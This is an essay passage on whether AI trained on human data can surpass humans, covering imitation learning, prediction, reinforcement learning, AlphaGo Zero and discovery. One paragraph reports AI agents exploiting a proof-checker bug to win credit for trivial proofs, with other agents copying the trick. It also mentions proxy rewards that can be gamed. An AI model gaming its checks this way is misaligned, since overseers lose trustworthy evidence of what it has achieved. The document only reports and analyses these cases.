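An imitator can sometimes outperform every person it imitates, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly when. This contradicts the strongest version of the argument, which holds that a learner cannot reach a level of performance that none of its examples shows. That claim seems most plausible for imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what demonstrators did. Pretraining is close to this, since a language model learns to continue text the way its writers did, so one would expect the model to do about as well as those writers and no better.

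### Why plain imitation doesn't beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this phenomenon its name and a definition. Suppose k experts supply the examples. In a situation x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses the output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each output earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward of anyone who chooses according to f. If f̂ is the model that results from training on the experts' choices, transcendence means that

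R(f̂) > max [R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(f_k)]

The model has to beat the best expert, which is harder than beating the average one.

Zhang and colleagues begin with an ideal imitator, which has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it. They assume that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given situation. The ideal imitator then learns the average of the experts' choices, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

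R(f̂) = [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)] / k

Sceptics are provably right that an imitator cannot outperform the best expert it learns from, if it picks each output exactly as often as the experts did as a group. Its success rate is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest. For example, if three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, their imitator finds it 60% of the time.

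### Favouring the likeliest move

Engineers don't have to use a trained model that way. They can change its temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest output more (when low) or less (when high). If the model learned to give output y the probability p(y), then at temperature T it chooses y with probability

p(y)^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all outputs

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1.

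Suppose many players have faced a chess position with seven reasonable moves, and each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. An imitator that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the others get 0.1² = 0.01 each. The imitator then finds the best move with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. If it always takes the most likely move, it is right every time, even though it learned that move from players who each chose it only 40% of the time.

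Zhang and colleagues point out that an imitator at a very low temperature in effect takes a vote among the experts and plays the most popular move. They prove that this beats the best expert, even if there is only one, as long as that expert's mistakes are random. It also works when the experts have different specialties. Suppose there are five kinds of position and five players, each perfect in a different kind and guessing at random among seven moves in the others. Each player is right about 31% of the time overall. In every kind of position, the best move gets about 31% of the choices and each other move about 11%, so an imitator that picks the most likely move is always right.

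The method backfires if people tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that in another position, players fall for a tempting blunder 50% of the time, find the best move 40% of the time, and play something else the remaining 10%. Lowering the temperature then makes the imitator worse:

| Temperature | Best move found, if mistakes are scattered | Best move found, if half the choices are the same blunder |
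|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Simon, the deaf boy who learned to sign from his parents, tended to turn the forms they used most often into rules. He therefore avoided their scattered errors but consistently made the mistake they usually made about vehicles.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board, and learned to predict how it continued. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. They counted a game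 as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

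The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model whose data stopped at 1000, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance only from 37.8% to 40% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of the blunders.

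Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less in the games rated up to 1500 than in the other two sets. They say that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. Their explanation is plausible but not established. The two successful models reached about the same level despite their different data, so another possible explanation is that 1500 is roughly the limit for a small network that plays without seeing the board.

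A gain of up to 500 points is large, but 1500 is the rating Lichess gives to newcomers. The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never exceed the level of its examples, but it falls far short of producing a machine that exceeds all people. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could have devised.

### Choosing among experts and combining what they know

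In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform the best member of the group it imitates. One is voting, which they call *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In *skill generalisation*, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

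The theorem about plain imitation does not cover selection, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about every subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If both wrote equally about everything, a plain imitator would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, without any change of temperature.

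For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a plain imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is how well expert a does on a question, g_a is the probability that text about that question comes from a, and E is the average over all questions. People must, on the whole, write more about the subjects they do better on than others. That probably holds for legal textbooks, but much less so for advice about diets.

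To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, so that none of it could already be in a model's training data. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on them. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model got over 80% of the facts right. In the selection test, each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was right almost every time. The mistakes in this test also seem to have been random, so voting may have contributed to the result.

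Combining facts was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose parts were both known to one expert. It learned almost all the single facts, but answered only 34% of the two-step questions that drew on two experts. Simple guessing strategies, such as naming the most common birthplace, would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could first write down the intermediate answer, it got more than 60% right, since each step then required only a fact from one expert. Gray's network had similar trouble without written steps.

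Learners can also be designed to judge which demonstrators are reliable. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates each demonstrator's skill and scores their choices before learning from them. In the hardest test, six demonstrators made the best choice only 5% to 15% of the time. The algorithm still outperformed every rival method, not counting "oracle" methods, which have information a real learner would lack.

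These results bear on Timothy Lee's comparison with a physics student, because a model that has learned from many subjects can answer each question at the level of the relevant specialists. If it can also combine what they know, its limit is what the whole group knows and what follows from that, which is well above the level of the group's best member. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of skills, so it doesn't show how an imitator could acquire an ability that none of its sources has even in part.

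### Prediction as a harder task than imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2023 that comparing pretraining to imitation is misleading, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagined a web page that lists numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it, for example 8,633, 89 and 97. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right comes to 8,633 first and has to find its factors to predict what follows. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage it either. He used the example to argue that the writer's ability does not limit the ability that perfect prediction would require.

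More ordinary texts have the same property. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a medical report on a patient who has become confused and developed tremors. The next sentence of the report gives the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor who wrote it was copying a laboratory result, but a model has to infer the result from the symptoms. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". The loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6, compared with about 0.36 if the word had been "elevated". Training adjusts the weights to make "normal" more likely in similar cases. Over many reports, this strengthens whatever in the network helps to predict what happens inside patients.

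*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* generalises the point by suggesting that we think of the internet as written by the whole universe, with people as the part that types. People publish the games of chess engines and the results of experiments they could not predict. Published text therefore contains some examples of performance above the human level and a great deal of evidence about things that no human can predict.

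Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that learning to predict text isn't inherently capped at human level, but objected to Yudkowsky's argument for this. He argued that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn from attempting it. Predicting winning lottery numbers is impossibly hard, for example, but trying to do it doesn't make people geniuses. Kulveit added that the human brain also spends much of its effort predicting sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that affects the senses, yet people have only ordinary human abilities. A learner with limited capacity uses it where it reduces errors most, so finding out what it learns requires examining its design and resources.

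Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a system trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He and Kulveit agree that it can, and I think they are right. But Kulveit's objection matters for anyone who goes further and infers from the difficulty of the task that language models will become superhuman.

Kulveit also distinguished systematic human errors, which are often easiest to predict by reproducing the thinking that leads to them, from random errors, which are usually not worth the effort of predicting. The chess example fits this distinction. A model that can't predict which mistake a player will make gives each possible mistake a small probability, and a low temperature then removes those mistakes. But when players share a mistake, the model learns to give it a high probability, and a low temperature makes the model repeat it consistently.

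So better prediction doesn't always mean better play. A model that could foresee each player's slips would give them a high probability, and lowering the temperature would no longer remove them. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actor, who can play a character less intelligent than the actor. But an actor who plays a poor chess player convincingly will make poor moves. Getting strong moves from a model that can make them requires either prompting for them, for instance by presenting the text as a game between two Stockfish engines, or training the model further.

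### Brahe's records of Mars

This problem doesn't arise with texts that record the world directly. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets. His records led to two discoveries that he didn't make himself. Johannes Kepler later used them to discover that planets move in ellipses, and that result helped Isaac Newton arrive at the law of gravitation.

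Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine an AI trained only on text from before 1602, which has to predict every position of Mars that Brahe recorded. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop, move backwards for some weeks and then go forward again. A model that predicted exactly when this would happen would have a lower loss, so training would strengthen whatever in the model could work it out, even though Brahe could not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to predict humans is enough, in principle, for it to surpass them.

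They make this claim only in principle, and leave open whether current designs, training methods and data are good enough. The thought experiment also leaves open what the model would find. Astronomers before Kepler predicted planetary positions with combinations of circles, and adding more circles can make such a scheme more accurate. Kepler rejected a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. A learner that tolerated a slightly larger error would have had no reason to look for the ellipse, and one that found the ellipse might still have had no reason to look for gravity.

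### Models that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment with simulated planets. They generated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

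The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, by which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet, supplying the correct force for 1% of the points in our own solar system. If the model had already been using something like gravity to predict orbits, these few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions for the other points were poor.

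In a larger test, the researchers trained the model further on the forces in thousands of simulated solar systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. From the model's answers for five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program then found Newton's law all five times. The model could not have inferred a light planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass hardly affects the planet's path, but the researchers allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training.

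Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but did not carry over to other tasks. They found something similar with models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which nearly always predicted legal moves. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same next moves would have been legal. The model had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move, as one would expect from Kulveit's objection.

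The study also included a small test of three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. The models failed to recognise that the law applied to this case. The test covered only five solar systems, and the companies that made the models have since released much stronger ones.

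### Why the orbit model failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the coordinates were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. It had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

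Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They solved this by adding small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for them.

They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. If Δ is the time between two observations, the laws of motion give approximately

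next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

A network that receives only the last two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that receives a hundred positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. To see which method each network used, the researchers checked how accurately a simple formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from the activity inside the network. A score of 1 means perfect recovery:

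| Positions available to the network | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short memory predicted positions using forces, as Newton did, while the one with a long memory used ellipses, as Kepler did. Neither had been given forces or ellipses as examples. This supports the core of the Brahe thought experiment, since a network trained only to predict positions found the ellipses that Brahe had missed. But its task was easier than Brahe's, because the simulated planets all orbited the same sun and the network had their exact positions relative to it, whereas Brahe observed Mars from a moving Earth.

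The results give less support to the idea that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors than calculating forces from two. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. The researchers got Newton's method by restricting the network to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Roitblat could reasonably count that choice among the things people supply. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the network, which did not produce a written law.

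Newton's law has a greater advantage when a learner must predict many kinds of motion, because it covers planets, moons, comets and falling stones, while an ellipse fitted to one planet doesn't help predict how a stone falls. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model that has found the underlying mechanism can handle cases very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. A model trained on real historical text would have examples of all these kinds of motion, though usually in words rather than coordinates. The version with Brahe's journals is probably impossible to run, because too little writing survives from before 1602. The language model talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of later text, according to Levine and colleagues, and was still weak by current standards.

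## Whether today's systems learn only from examples

The first premise, that machines learn only from examples, is true of pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that companies use to train language models further. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, these later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

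### Attempt, check, reward, adjust

Suppose an engineer wants a language model to get better at mathematics and has a set of problems with known answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Attempt: the model writes, say, eight solutions to one problem. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. Check: a program compares each final answer with the correct one and ignores the working.
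3. Reward: a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
4. Adjust: the training program changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions that did better than the group's average, and less likely to write the others.

One widely used method, GRPO, decides how strongly to push each solution up or down by calculating its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

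If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The model wrote these solutions itself, and most of them may be wrong, so they are not examples in the sense the argument needs: items from which a learner picks up an ability that somebody else has already shown. The new information comes from checking the solutions, because neither the model nor its earlier data determined whether each one would work. The boy in the *Meno* similarly learned from the area of his square that his first two guesses were wrong.

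A known answer to a problem can fairly be called an example, much like the label on a photograph, but the engineer never shows the model the reasoning that leads to it. Some tasks don't even need a known answer, because a program can check an attempt without having a solution to compare it with. The rules of a game determine who won, a test determines whether code runs correctly, and a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has written before.

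### If rewarded attempts count as examples

The defender's better reply is that a rewarded attempt becomes an example once the model trains on it. This is literally true of rejection fine-tuning, a method in which engineers keep the successful attempts, throw away the rest, and train the model to predict the successes as if people had written them.

Accepting this keeps the first premise true, but the second premise then no longer prevents the model from improving. Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems it tries. The attempts that pass the check are all correct, so the data for the next round are better than the model's average output. If training on them produces a model that solves a third of the problems, that model can then collect successes on harder ones. The second premise allows a learner to reach any level shown in its examples, and this learner keeps producing examples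 that are better than its own average. The strongest version of the argument also depends on the data coming from humans, but the model generates these data itself.

The defender therefore has to choose between a narrow meaning of "example", which makes the first premise false, and a broad one, under which the second premise no longer limits what a system can learn. The objection is still right that a model must produce a successful attempt before any check can reward it. Experiments are needed to determine how much a learner can find by itself.

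### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. Its network first learned to imitate people, training on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. After this, it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

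AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, and it then trained its network to predict the moves this search favoured and the eventual winner. The search chose better moves than the network could alone, so the network always had slightly better play than its own to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version trained for 40 days, on 29 million games, and won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest of the programs that had started from human play.

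DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner can perform better than any example people give it. People still supplied much of the system, including the network design, the search method and the rules of Go, which let the program determine the winner automatically. Go was also an existing skill, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of ability. Silver and Sutton admit that programs of this type never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

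### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton think that when AI researchers turned from such programs to language models, their systems became far more general by learning from human text but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes restoring that ability by having machines learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods.

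Silver and Sutton's warning about human data also covers some reinforcement learning. If an expert only reads a model's cake recipe before scoring it, the model can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded, because it measures what an action led to rather than what somebody expected. They suggest that a system could pick its rewards to suit a user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

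This is harder than Go because a system could raise a user's step count without making them fitter, and it can take years to find out whether advice improved someone's health. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward as they go, but this helps only to the extent that users notice what has gone wrong.

Someone can thus accept that human examples limit how capable a system trained on them can become, and still expect machines to far surpass people. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Sequoia Capital's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, says that the company uses reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data. The announcement describes what the company hopes to achieve but reports no results.

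### Measuring what a model can already do

Language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, begin reinforcement learning with an enormous amount of human writing behind them. The training may therefore only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has. To test this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

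pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem in one attempt but a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Here is how a test with just two problems might come out:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

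The trained model looks much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of practice problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

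Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had answered correctly in one set of school problems. For 24 of them, it had written at least one valid chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The original models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems it couldn't solve before. This is good evidence for the defender, since the new abilities came from examples, not rewards.

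But a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. We wouldn't say a student could prove a theorem if they had proved it once in 256 tries and couldn't tell which try had worked. Raising the success rate to 90% is a real gain, whatever we call it.

The number of attempts allowed also matters. Yue and colleagues note that with enough attempts, even random words would include the right solution. AlphaGo Zero began as a random player that could in principle have produced any game the finished program later won. But with about 200 choices per move, its chance of playing a particular 200-move game was around 1 in 10^460. The possibility of producing such a game doesn't mean that the random player already knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues' argument is stronger because they used realistic numbers of attempts. They attribute the limit to current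 methods and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might remove it.

### Learning to combine old skills

A model can't learn much new by training on problems it could already solve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this explained the discouraging results, so in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* they invented a task that no pretraining text could contain. It had 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

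A language model with 8 billion weights first learned each function separately. It then practised by reinforcement learning, without seeing the definitions again. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that it had never practised combining.

Practising single functions did little to help the model combine them. It got about 90% of single functions right, so if combining them took no extra skill, it should have scored about 81% with two functions and 73% with three. Instead, it scored below 25% with two and close to zero with three. When the researchers rewarded it for solving two-function problems, its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four, although it had practised neither. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems barely changed its accuracy on the longer ones. The skill it learned through rewards also carried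 over to a number puzzle in which it had learned the single steps but had not practised combining them.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. Their small transformer learned from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to shrink a long string to a single letter, and earned a reward only if that letter was correct. The harder strings needed more steps than the model's output limit allowed, so it had to find shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", for example, a shortcut can turn "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data contained the rules but no shortcuts.

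At each of the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 16 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, though they were harder than any it had practised. It started with the single rules and discovered shortcuts later, which became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training. A short run would therefore have missed most of the effect, which fits an earlier claim by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as Abdulsalam and colleagues report it, that prolonged training can make a model able to solve problems that were originally out of its reach.

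The experiment also bears on whether the model was learning only from its own successes. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successes, and it levelled off early because the model also learned to copy invalid steps that happened to do no harm in successful solutions. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that appear mostly in failures become less likely. The model was therefore also learning from failed attempts, which are not examples of the ability by anyone's definition.

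The output limit makes the gain look larger than it was. It ruled out the slow method that the pretrained model could already use, and with more room that model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. A second test, on simplifying logic circuits, had a similar limit. A language model with 4 billion weights solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40 at four levels that its starting version could rarely solve in 1,024 attempts. In seven circuits out of nine, it also correctly simplified "X or (Y XOR Y)" to X, which works because XOR of anything with itself is 0. Nobody had shown it this simplification, and training had never required it.

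### When the rewards never come

These gains depended on what the models had learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data and found that the shortcuts appeared reliably only if the data contained consecutive shrinking steps. When the same number of shrinking steps was scattered among other moves, the shortcuts did not appear reliably.

They depended on early successes too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five language models on mathematics problems and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to problems on which every attempt fails, which give no training signal under the advantage formula. They then added worked solutions from a teacher to 20 problems near the edge of what each model could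 do, followed this with more reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 ended up 9.8 points higher than in the original models. A few examples can therefore help a model start learning on problems where it always fails.

Training on easier problems may serve the same purpose as examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement when the model had the separate skills but had never seen combined problems. The model improved substantially when its earlier training included examples of two-part chains. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve by luck, whereas a model that starts with chains of three or more may never earn a reward.

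Other studies also find that models need practice at combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems joined together. One model with 4 billion weights then solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) finds that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that practised a number puzzle could then solve larger puzzles and build solutions with structures they had not practised, though some structures remained difficult.

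Models have had more trouble with problems that require a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved models on the kinds of mathematics problem they had practised, but accuracy stayed near zero on most tests that required a new strategy.

Most plausibly, reinforcement learning can build abilities that the pretrained model didn't have in any practical sense, but it builds them from parts the model already had. The defender can fairly say that those parts came from examples. But human inventors also work with what they have learned, so the origin of the parts does not show that the results are limited to what the examples contained. The studies used models with at most 32 billion weights, and outsiders usually cannot run the same before-and-after comparison on the companies' largest models, including those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

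### Robots and tasks their operators could not demonstrate

Robots often learn by imitating people who operate them by remote control. This seems to require an operator who can do the task. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, September 2026) covers three tasks at which skilled operators nearly always failed. A two-armed robot had to move a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, pass a marker from one gripper to the other and stand it upright, or pour from a wine bottle into a glass.

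The operators could not do these things, but they could tell what went wrong. An AI coding agent read a description of each task, listed likely failures, and wrote a program that altered the operator's commands when they risked one of them. For example, it kept the two arms at the same height while they carried the plate. After every ten attempts it studied the recordings and revised the program. The robot then learned by imitation from the assisted attempts, including failed ones, and the same program corrected its commands when it worked alone. The successes out of ten were:

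| | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without help | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator with a human expert's corrections | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Operator with the AI-written corrections | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Robot alone, with the corrections | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Same trained robot, without the corrections | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot still learned from examples, without reinforcement learning, but the examples showed a performance that the operators could not have produced by themselves. What the operators could not supply came from knowledge of what failure looks like.

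The title slightly overstates the result. Most people can carry a plate of tomatoes by hand, so the operators struggled because they were working by remote control. The robot also did no better than the assisted operators, and with ten trials per result, a difference of one or two successes means little. But the study does show that the data a robot imitates can be better than the best unaided human demonstration.

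### Human data as a bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways in which dependence on human data might hold AI back. One is the "data wall": companies may run out of good text because their models have been growing faster than the supply. Training on unfiltered model output risks the model collapse that Holloway cites. But a model that uses more computing power to search for, check and improve its answers can produce better text than its first attempt, and the next model can learn from that text. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. Models can also learn from simulations and from their own interactions with their surroundings. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data could slow progress but is probably not a fundamental obstacle.

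The other possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", is closer to the second premise. Human writing already contains the concepts people have formed, so a model may become very good at combining them without being able to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on text from before Newton would derive general relativity. They also claim that current models have no mechanism for discovering a concept such as force from scratch.

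That last claim is probably too strong. Liu and colleagues' small network inferred forces from planetary positions alone, although the researchers had to limit its memory to get this result.

Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and suggest that overcoming it may require learning through interaction. Progress would then depend partly on how fast experiments can run, which is Lee's point about the light-bulb filament. Genewein and colleagues add that even if each system stopped near the human level, many working together might achieve far more than people can.

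Unlike learning from examples, learning from one's own attempts is only as good as the check on those attempts. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the proof checker. The bug let it replace a problem with a trivial one and receive credit for a proof. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

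## What would count as new, and what AI systems have discovered

AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. Whether these proofs count against the second premise depends on what "new" means, and the word has at least four uses. A new output is a sentence, picture or game that nobody has produced before. A new method is a way of getting results that also works on other cases. A new ability lets a system do tasks that it couldn't do before. A new kind of mind would be organised differently from existing minds as a whole, perhaps as an octopus's mind differs from a person's, since most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

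New outputs are easy to produce, since even a program that picks words at random makes new sentences. The second premise concerns a "kind of intelligence", which could mean a method, an ability or a mind. A critic who points to a new proof and a defender who is waiting for a new kind of mind are therefore arguing about different claims.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem alone has had an idea of the first kind. The distinction helps with machines because a model's training data may have contained the solution to a textbook problem, but cannot have contained a proof that nobody had found. The data could still have included unpublished hints, and one of the disputes below is about that possibility.

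### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden described three ways of being creative. The first, combination, puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. The second, exploration, finds something that an accepted set of rules allows but nobody had noticed. An example is a move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The rules of Go had always permitted the move, but AlphaGo's own network estimated that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times, and commentators first took it for a mistake.

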